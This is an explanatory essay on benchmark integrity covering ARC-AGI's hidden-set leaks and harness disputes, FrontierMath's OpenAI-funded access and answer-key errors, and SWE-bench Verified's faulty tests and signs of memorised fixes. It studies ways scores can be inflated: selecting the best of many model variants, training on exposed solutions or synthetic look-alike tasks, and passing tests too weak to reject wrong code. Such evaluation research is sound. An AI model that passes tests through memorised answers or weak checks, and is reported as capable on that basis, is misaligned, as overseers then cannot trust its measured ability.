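The middle set may leak because the foundation has to send its games to the companies' servers. In ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation requires every provider to agree not to retain the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time. It can do little to check what happens on a company's servers. It also forbids web search during tests, since a model's search queries could reveal a task to others.

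Each test adds to the exposure. The foundation ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on both harnesses, so OpenAI's servers received the 55 games up to 12 times. A successful playthrough shows how to win a game, even though the company does not get an answer key.

Contest entries run offline, so the private set is much safer. But commercial models are never tested on it, so the scores that attract the most attention come from the less secure of the two hidden sets.

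### What a gap between two scores can reveal

The foundation compares each system's scores on the public and semi-private sets to look for overfitting. To earn a verified score, an open-source system's two scores must differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 points on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 points on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones on ARC-AGI-1, while the two sets are closely matched on ARC-AGI-2. For commercial models, the foundation sets no limit but tracks how the gap changes over time.

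A gap has at least three causes, which simple arithmetic can separate:

public score − semi-private score = d + u − v.

Here d is how much easier the public set is for a system that has seen neither set, u is what the system gained from exposure to the public tasks, and v is what it gained from leaked semi-private tasks. The foundation observes only the total, so if both sets have leaked equally, u and v cancel and the gap looks normal.

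If the public ARC-AGI-3 games are 10 points harder than the hidden ones, d is −10. A system that gained nothing from studying the public games then has a gap of −10, and one that gained 20 points has a gap of +10. Both pass because the rule uses only the size of the gap.

The test for leaks has a similar problem. The policy treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private set has leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores start out higher and a leak raises the semi-private score. But if semi-private scores start out higher, as the foundation now expects on ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap. On any version, the gap also narrows as a model approaches 100% on both sets, even without a leak.

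Chance matters too, especially for the three-point limit on ARC-AGI-2, whose public and semi-private test sets have 120 tasks each. If an honest system has a 90% chance of solving any task in either set, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 120), or 3.9 points. That difference would exceed the limit more than four times in ten. Matching the sets task by task would reduce this error, but probably not enough to make the three-point limit reliable. The 15-point limit on ARC-AGI-3 is more sensible. If a system's scores on single games have a standard deviation of 35 points, the difference between its average scores on 25 public and 55 semi-private games has a standard error of about 8 points.

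The check can still catch a large gap, such as a system that scores 90% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and 40% on hidden ones. To detect a smaller gap, the foundation would need an independent estimate of d, which it could get by comparing human results on both sets, as was done for GSM1k.

### Which ARC-AGI-3 set is harder?

The foundation has given opposite answers about whether the public games are easier than the hidden ones. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, whose text is dated 20 April 2026, it says the public games are "materially easier than the private set" and that it designed them to be easier for both people and AI. In a November 2026 copy of the testing policy, it says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so it expects higher semi-private scores.

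One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, has scores on both the public and the semi-private games. It scored 13.3% on the public games when OpenAI ran it with the official harness in July, and its official score on the semi-private games is 7.8%. The higher public score agrees with the launch paper, but with only 25 public games, a difference of 5.5 points could easily be chance. The model may also have trained on material about those games. ARC Prize (2026) also notes that one prize-winner in its contest found the public games a poor guide to scores on hidden ones, but does not say whether the public scores were too high or too low.

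Both statements could be true, since the launch paper describes what the designers intended, while the policy may reflect what stronger models later scored. Difficulty can also depend on the model, since a weak model may fail at the first unfamiliar control and a strong one only at the last level. The available evidence does not settle the question, but the foundation could settle it for people by publishing human solve rates for the semi-private games without revealing the games.

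### Overfitting to tasks that stayed hidden

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues concluded that leading models had absorbed large amounts of ARC-like data and that this helped them on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They did not claim that any hidden task had leaked.

A developer can prepare for the hidden tasks without seeing them. It can ask a model to invent thousands of similar puzzles, have the model solve them, check the solutions automatically, train on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeat. If the hidden tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones, a few million invented puzzles may include something close to most of the hidden ones. This is task contamination on a large scale, even though no hidden task has leaked.

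The evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in which the foundation's prompt contained grids of integers and did not mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid". ARC-AGI assigns these colours to 3 and 6. The pairing is arbitrary, so the model must have learned it, and it recognised the benchmark from the format alone.

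That is good evidence of familiarity but weak evidence of an inflated score. The colour code is public, and a model could have learned it from the benchmark's code or from discussions of the benchmark. Knowing that 3 means green does not help a model find a task's rule. The published example also comes from a single model. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much the familiarity helped or whether anyone trained on such data deliberately.

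Later results are consistent with their conclusion but do not prove it. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored above 90% on both grid-puzzle versions but only 7.8% on the games, as Alberto reports in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. A skill specific to grid puzzles would produce this pattern, but so would a weakness in exploration or memory, which the puzzles do not test. The standard harness also accounted for part of the gap.

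The foundation changed the design of ARC-AGI-3 in response. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has more than four hidden games for every public one. The designers deliberately gave the hidden games rules that the public ones do not use. To test for novelty, they also wrote separate programs to solve each of two games. They considered the games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as the two separate programs combined.

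This makes targeted practice harder, but a developer can still generate thousands of small games without instructions. When Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* named targeted training data and reinforcement learning as plausible reasons and noted narrower gains in independent tests. Anthropic had not explained the improvement, so these reasons are unconfirmed.

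### One model, two honest scores

At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It refused to use special harnesses for official scores because it had evidence that they can mislead. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after studying three public games. On a variant of one other game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0.0% without it, but on another it scored 0.0% both ways. A harness like this contains its designers' ideas about the games, so the score partly measures those ideas.

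In July, OpenAI objected that the plain set-up was not neutral. Its models write private reasoning before each move, and the official harness discarded that reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

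Neither setting contains any advice about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its own products. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation replied that official scores use one standardised approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to the article, the disagreement is over whether the foundation had used an older type of interface that lacked features found in Claude's interface. The July ranking, with Opus 5 far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, may therefore partly reflect which company's interface suited the official software.

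Since September, the foundation has reported two scores, one from its standard harness and one from the provider adapter. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and allows compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
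|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made almost no difference with the adapter but mattered greatly with the standard harness, where the model oddly did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

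The standard harness is better for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions and anyone can read the notes it relied on. ARC Prize also argues that a future general intelligence should be able to work with such a simple interface. The adapter score is a better guide to what customers will get, since they use the model with its memory intact. It is arguably closer to the human test too, because the people in San Francisco had no notepad but could remember their reasoning between moves. The adapter's weakness is that the foundation can't see the preserved reasoning, so outsiders have to take more on trust.

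The gap between models depends on whether they use the adapter. By Faisal's figures, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Google's Gemini 4 Argon by about 20 points on the standard harness (70.3% to 49.8%) but by only 2.5 points with the adapter (100% to 97.5%). Claude Fable 5.2 beats both on the standard harness but has no adapter score, so the three can't be ranked with the adapter.

Many reports exaggerated GPT-6 Astra's progress by mixing the two columns, comparing its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes this mistake and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made it too. On the standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase within about two months.

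### Who runs the tests and who pays

Greg Kamradt is the foundation's president and sits on its board with Chollet and Knoop. The foundation takes donations from individuals, foundations and AI companies. In November 2025, ARC Prize launched ARC Prize Verified, a programme that certifies scores on the hidden tasks, and announced that five AI companies would help pay for ARC-AGI-3. Donors get no early access to hidden tasks and no say over methods or timing, and the foundation promises to disclose every donation.

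Board members and staff must disclose any shares, advisory roles, or past or pending jobs at a company whose models they test, and must stay out of decisions about that company. These rules address personal conflicts, but they cannot address the foundation's interest in keeping its donors, because everyone on the board shares it. The rules also allow other kinds of closeness to these companies. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted Kamradt calling Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested.

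An academic panel provides outside oversight by reviewing the methods and the policy, but not individual results. It launched with four members and the foundation expected to add more, but the current policy lists three: Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra.

The foundation chooses which models to test. A commercial model qualifies only if its interface earns more than $10 million a month, because the foundation reasons that a company with that many customers needs a model that works well in general. Companies do face this pressure, but they can still train on puzzles as well, and they have a reason to because a record score is useful publicity at a launch. Smaller developers can post scores on a community leaderboard, but the foundation does not normally verify those scores.

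Results must appear within 30 days of a model's release, or within 30 days of the test if the model is already public, so a company cannot hide a bad score for a model it releases. But the deadline for an unreleased model starts only on release, so a company could have several variants tested and release the best, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. The foundation says its tests are not a development tool, but it does not limit how many variants a company can have tested.

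ARC Prize's policy limits spending on each semi-private run to $10,000. Claude Opus 4.8 exceeded that limit around June, and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* promised a fixed maximum per game. All 12 GPT-6 Astra runs then cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, or about $359,000 in total at retail prices. The foundation accepts free credits from the companies it tests, so it may not have paid that much itself. Applying a cap to some models and not others can change the ranking, because a model stopped early to limit spending would score lower.

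If the foundation suspects cheating, it investigates, and the board decides what to do after hearing the panel's advice. The board can remove a result, publicly declare it invalid, and ban the company from future tests, permanently if necessary. Because the board would be judging a possible donor, letting the panel make the final decision in such cases would be an easy improvement.

### New versions or a long series

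ARC Prize's two main defences against leaks are new versions and the agreements not to retain data. A leaked task loses most of its value when a new version replaces it, and the designers can also use the new version to test abilities that the old format missed. By contrast, RobustBench has kept the same standard attack since 2020, which keeps results comparable but lets developers tailor their models to a known attack.

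Each version has had a shorter useful life than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 distinguished stronger systems from weaker ones for at least five years. A commercial model passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months after the benchmark's release, and GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months, although scores with the standard harness can still improve. At this pace, a yearly schedule may be too slow. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, which is meant to test whether systems can invent new ideas, in the first quarter of 2027.

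Because the versions are scored differently, no one can track progress from 2019 to 2026 on a single scale. In the same month, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3. The first two numbers are shares of puzzles solved and the third is a squared measure of efficiency, so the drop does not measure how much harder the ARC-AGI-3 games are. The human baselines do not provide a common scale either, because the foundation used two expert-level scores for ARC-AGI-1, a minimum of two solvers per task for ARC-AGI-2 and the median successful player for ARC-AGI-3.

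The conditions have changed even within ARC-AGI-3. The foundation altered the scoring in April and reworded the standard prompt around June to encourage models to carry notes forward. The scoring change added only about half a point. The effect of the new prompt is less certain, but it could matter because memory is so important in this test. A separate version number for each combination of scoring rule and prompt would show readers which scores they can compare.

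Testing new models on older versions too, as the foundation did with Opus 5, keeps some continuity, but only while the old version can still distinguish between models. The leading models now score too close to the ceiling on ARC-AGI-1 for that. Having a small group of people attempt tasks from all three versions under the same conditions would provide a more lasting link. Their results would show how much harder each version is for people, which is the comparison the series was designed to make.

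## FrontierMath: a sponsor with access and a corrected second version

ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies but gives donors no early access to its hidden tasks. By contrast, OpenAI paid for the first 300 problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, and it owned them and could read most of the solutions. In 2026 Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, almost none of which had ever been public.

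### Hard problems with short answers

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) announced a benchmark of new problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. The problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve. A program can check each answer, which may be a large whole number, a matrix or a formula. Reviewers looked for shortcuts and wanted less than a 1% chance that a model could guess the answer.

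The first full version had 350 problems. The 300 in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are research level. Epoch published 12 problems as samples and kept the rest private. A model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting an answer, which earns one point or none.

Checking only the final answer makes scoring easy and objective, but a model can reach the right answer by a route the problem's author did not intend. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one Tier 4 problem by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

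### From under 2% to saturation

At launch, none of the six models Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The table shows some later results. The Gemini figures come from Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and the GPT-5.2 Pro figure comes from its *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Reported | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
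| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% | v1 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | v1 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | v1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | v2 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 98% | v2 |

OpenAI reported the last figure itself. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that, in the same month, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

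The human baseline is rough. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimates from a team competition that an average team would solve about 30% of the benchmark, and all the teams together 52%. Epoch adjusted these figures because the competition had a different mix of problems from the benchmark. The same adjustment would give o4-mini about 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the human figures may be much too high.

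### What OpenAI paid for

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible sponsors and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. Under the contract, Epoch could not disclose OpenAI's role without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November 2024 announcement but did not get it until shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its model o3 and reported a score of about 25%. Epoch then thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper but did not explain who owned the problems or who could read them.

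In January 2025, TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quoted Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, as saying that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly to FrontierMath did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access to it. Most told Hong they were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known.

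Epoch AI set out the terms that month in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could read all the statements and most of the solutions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch was also preparing a holdout set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions.

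Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, publicly called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu also said OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch conceded that it could have told contributors an AI company was paying without breaching its contract, even if it could not name the company. It promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

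Epoch's later reports do give these details. By early 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems and neither for the other 20. Epoch also discloses that Google commissioned Epoch's report on Deep Think and that xAI paid for a test of Grok 4. Epoch says it kept editorial control in both cases.

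The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the holdout set was not a real one, because OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve 50 problems just as Epoch could, and no rival had the same opportunity. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had said the holdout would contain problems OpenAI had never seen, but the final terms did not provide for this. Glazer believed o3's score was genuine and saw no incentive for OpenAI to lie. Romer replied that a technology company can gain from a false claim even if the truth comes out later, because by then it may dominate the market.

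Romer was right about the holdout for Tiers 1 to 3, since a few hundred days of expert work would cost OpenAI very little. The 20 fully hidden problems in Tier 4 are a better safeguard. Epoch tested o3 after its release and has continued to test OpenAI's models, contrary to Romer's prediction that OpenAI would not allow an independent assessment of o3.

Some critics worried less about false scores than about helping one company improve its models. A hard test that a company can run in-house every day is more useful for research than a single score from an outside evaluator. A promise not to train on the problems does not address this objection.

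### What access could do to a score

OpenAI could have used its access in at least three ways, though there is no public evidence that it used any of them. One would be to train on the solutions, which could greatly raise the score on the exposed problems but would help much less on hidden ones. Training on them should therefore leave a gap between the two scores.

OpenAI could also have used the problems to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it tested 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 20%, on 180 problems, the size of the set it seems to have used for o3. Each score would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the highest of the 20 scores would average about 26%. If the true accuracy were 2%, the highest score would average only about 4%. Choosing the highest-scoring version could therefore have raised o3's result by several points, but it could not have produced the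 jump from 2% to 25%.

The third way would be to study the problems and write thousands of similar ones for practice. This would also improve scores on hidden problems, so comparing scores on exposed and hidden problems would not reveal it.

Epoch published that comparison for two of OpenAI's models. "Exposed" in the table means that OpenAI had both the problem and its solution.

| Model and tier | Exposed problems solved | Held-out problems solved |
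|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Both models did better on the hidden Tier 4 problems, the opposite of what training on the solutions would produce. Epoch saw no evidence of overfitting in the first result and found neither of the other two differences statistically significant. But the samples are too small to prove much. In Tiers 1 to 3, the 10-point lead on exposed problems has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so the true difference could be from about −5 to 25 points.

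The Tier 4 gap is large enough to suggest that the hidden problems were easier or had fewer faulty answers, and either could mask a modest benefit from access. Epoch could check this by publishing the same comparison for models from Anthropic and Google. If those models also scored 30 points higher on the hidden problems, the two groups of problems would clearly differ in difficulty or quality.

The rankings provide better evidence. Most developers had only the 12 public samples, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led both parts of the benchmark in June 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reported Tier 4 scores of 88% for Fable 5 and about 75% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model can evidently score very highly without privileged access, but OpenAI may still have benefited from having it.

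Like ARC Prize, Epoch has to send its hidden problems to the servers that run commercial models. It tested DeepSeek-V3.2 through another hosting company to keep the problems away from the developer. That service failed so often that Epoch scored the model on 100 randomly chosen problems from Tiers 1 to 3.

### The correction of June 2026

On 11 May 2026, Epoch posted a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

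The second version appeared on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five from Tiers 1 to 3 and seven from Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. The new version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4. These counts include the 12 public problems.

Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) and reported that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. This would be expected if wrong answer keys had lowered every strong model's score by about the same amount. The original scores would usually have identified the better of two models, but they underestimated how much mathematics AI could do.

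Epoch AI had made such an estimate itself in October 2025. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) combined more than 120 runs of many models, which together had solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%. GPT-5 solved 29% in one run and 46% across 32 runs, with smaller gains each time the number of runs doubled. Extrapolating from these shrinking gains, Epoch predicted that the share solved by all the models together would level off below 70%, even with more runs.

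At the time, 125 private problems remained unsolved. Epoch later corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. The two groups probably overlapped a great deal, though not necessarily completely, since a model can occasionally match a faulty key. The apparent limit on the models' ability was therefore partly due to errors in the answer key. Epoch ran GPT-5 another 100 times on ten unsolved problems, but this could not distinguish a problem that was too hard from one whose official answer was wrong.

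### Why the errors went unnoticed

Epoch's early estimates of the error rate were far too low. At launch, second reviews of a random sample of problems had found errors in about 1 in 20. In October 2025, Epoch gave the original estimate as 7%, knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

If 42% of problems are faulty, the chance of finding at most one faulty problem in a random sample of 20 is less than one in 3,000, so bad luck in the sample can't explain the difference. The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors or used a narrower definition of an error.

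Keeping the problems private made the errors harder to find. The public could check only the 12 samples, and one of those had a faulty statement until January 2026. Several models had been giving the right answer to that problem as written. OpenAI could have checked the 237 solutions it held, but Epoch's changelogs do not mention any corrections from OpenAI.

The difficulty of the problems also delayed the discovery of errors. Checking one properly can take an expert days, and when the best model solves only 2% of a test, a mismatch between its answer and the key is little reason to suspect the key. Once models solve most of the problems, a mismatch is much stronger evidence of an error in the key, especially if several models agree on a different answer. Publishing the problems in 2024 would probably have exposed some errors sooner, but perhaps not most of them.

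Organisers can make such disagreements part of the scoring. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of factual claims in AI-written research reports. When a model's answer differs from the official label, the model has to submit evidence. An auditor compares that evidence with the existing justification and changes the label if the model's evidence is stronger. The model is scored only after this review. Experts working alone correctly judged 60.8% of a hidden set of claims with known answers, and their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds of auditing.

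Reviewing only the answers where a model disagrees with the key tends to bias scores upward, because nobody rechecks wrong answers in the key that the model happens to match. Organisers of a mathematics benchmark could reduce this bias by also rechecking a random sample of answers where the models and the key agree.

Epoch's later benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), has no answer key. It consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, or 3%. No sponsor can read the solutions in advance, because nobody has them. The organisers still have to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly, and a problem loses much of its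 value as a test once someone publishes a proof.

### Changing a benchmark without mixing its scores

The harness used for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* fixes the prompt, the versions of the Python libraries and a 30-second limit for each piece of code. A model must submit its answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the test ends at one million. All of this must stay the same within a version, along with the problems, the answer key and the program that compares answers.

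In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because models were increasingly hitting it. In an earlier test on the same problems, GPT-5's score rose from 25% to 29% with the higher limit, though some of the gain may have been chance. Scores for the same model can differ much more between organisations. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, while Epoch measured 11%. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems.

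Epoch handled old scores differently depending on what had changed. For the second version, it first rescored some notable models, according to an Epoch post collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

| What changed | What Epoch did with old scores |
|---|---|
| The token limit rose tenfold (November 2025) | Reran a selection of recent, strong models |
| The grader had rejected right answers to one problem (January 2026) | Regraded the answers it had saved |
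| The statement of one problem was wrong (January 2026) | Reran that problem for models above 10% on Tier 4 |
| 147 problems were faulty (June 2026) | Started v2, rescored selected models and kept the v1 page online |

These choices suggest some practical rules. If only the answer key or the grader was wrong, the organiser should regrade every saved answer, which takes little work. If the wording of a problem changes, the models have to attempt it again. A change to the harness can affect every problem, so it requires a full rerun. Scores for old models that are no longer available should stay on the old version's page and be left out of the new ranking.

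Suppose a model solved 145 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 of v1, or 50%. If the corrections make 20 more of its answers right and remove five problems it had failed, its score becomes 165 out of 285, or 58%, although the model is the same. A chart that joins v1 scores to v2 scores would show this as progress. The Decoder's article compares Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 with a score below 10% for Opus 4.5 in early 2026. If the older score comes from v1, the corrected answer key accounts for part of the increase, though surely not most of it.

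A useful label for Fable 5's score would be "Tier 4 v2, private problems, Epoch's harness, maximum reasoning effort, June 2026". The harness belongs in the label because Epoch tested Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on their developers' apps and websites, where Deep Think could search the web. Epoch's standard harness did not allow web search. Web access can matter on this benchmark. In the October 2025 analysis, ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had solved.

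### Separate versions for tasks, data, models and code

Epoch used a single version number for all these changes. The move from 1.1.2 to 1.1.3 was a software update, while the move to 1.1.4 changed several models' scores. Readers have to check the changelog to tell which kind of change occurred.

*Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) describes how MTEB, a large benchmark for the embedding models that turn texts into lists of numbers, versions its tasks, datasets, models and software separately. A task gets a new version when the evaluation procedure changes, and a dataset gets one when maintainers fix wrong labels or duplicates. Each model entry points to a particular checkpoint or commercial release. The published results record which versions of the software, data and model produced them. If a model's score changes, researchers can check whether the data or software changed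 before they conclude that the model improved.

This works best when both the model and the data are public. Anyone can rerun an open model on an old MTEB dataset, but only Epoch can score a model on all of FrontierMath's private problems. For commercial models, MTEB's maintainers still have to trust that a company serves the same model under the same name.

Version numbers also help only if maintainers follow their own rules. MTEB's software uses semantic versioning, in which a release that changes only the middle or last part of the number should not break existing programs. While expanding the benchmark to more languages, the maintainers sometimes put breaking changes into such releases, which confused and frustrated regular users. Chung and colleagues accept the criticism and say they now pay more attention to compatibility.

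Labels can also show how much a developer had practised on a benchmark. MTEB asks developers which of its datasets they trained on and computes

z = 1 − (datasets used in training / all datasets in the benchmark).

A model trained on two of 40 datasets would get 0.95. At first, the leaderboard showed only models that scored 1 or whose training data were unknown. This hid strong models whose developers had disclosed training on some of the datasets, but not models whose developers had disclosed nothing. The maintainers therefore removed the filter and showed the information about training data beside the scores. FrontierMath's leaderboard could similarly mark OpenAI's models as coming from a developer with access to the problems, and show their scores on the hidden problems separately.

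## SWE-bench: a standard that was withdrawn, and its successor

FrontierMath's errors persisted partly because its problems were private. The coding benchmark SWE-bench has been public since 2023, but its errors persisted too, and models could learn its published answers in training. OpenAI helped produce a cleaned version in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. It then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation less than five months later.

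### From a bug report to a graded task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, people report faults and request features by opening an "issue". Someone then submits code changes that resolve it, usually with new tests. SWE-bench uses resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects. As OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains, a model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue without seeing the tests.

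Two groups of tests then grade the result. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass after the human fix, so they check whether the model has resolved the issue. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether the model has broken anything else. The model has to pass every test in both groups.

This design is weak because programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix. In a task from the scikit-learn library, the issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The tests require a warning whose exact wording the programmers settled on later, in a discussion the model can't see.

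OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators therefore had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for vague descriptions and for tests that reject valid solutions. The team dropped any task that at least one developer rated 2 or 3 or flagged for another major problem, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks, keeping as many long ones as possible, to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new benchmark, up from 16% on the original. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the team had evidently removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

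### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. On 23 February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault the engineers found.

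The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that was missing from the description. For example, the tests for one task import a function called get_annotation, so a working solution that gives the function another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one human fix resolved three issues and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

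About 82 tasks are faulty (59.4% of the 138 audited), or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all of them would score at most 83.6% (418 of 500), so the best score was less than three points below that limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* mistakenly applied the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. The true share of faulty tasks could still be above 16.4%, because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed. Tests too weak to reject a wrong solution would mostly be in the 362 tasks it did not audit.

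Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, looked for weak tests of this kind. They had an AI agent write new tests for requirements in each task's description, and kept only tests that the human fix passed. A second agent then checked that the description asked for the behaviour tested. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed on five coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, 34.4% failed at least one valid new test. This figure depends on how AI agents read the descriptions, and it covers all five benchmarks together, not SWE-bench Verified alone.

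Many faults could get past three reviewers per task because the original benchmark had so many. Suppose that 73% of its tasks were faulty and that each reviewer independently missed 40% of those. All three would then miss 6.4% of the faulty tasks. The team would remove 68.3% of all tasks, as it did, and about 15% of the remaining tasks would be faulty. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% for this share and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

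### Signs that models had memorised the fixes

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Programming skill is little help when the tests require a name that the description doesn't give, because a model has to guess the name or already know it. In one task from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only. While working on it, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, roughly as much as the best score had risen in six months.

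Memory is one possible explanation, but a model might also guess an obvious name or look up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) points out that the software environment for SWE-bench tasks used to include later project history that contained the fix. OpenAI does not discuss this possibility for the 31 tasks. In the Django example, though, GPT-5.2 was unsure whether the parameter dated from version 4.1 or 4.2, which suggests that it was remembering the answer rather than looking it up.

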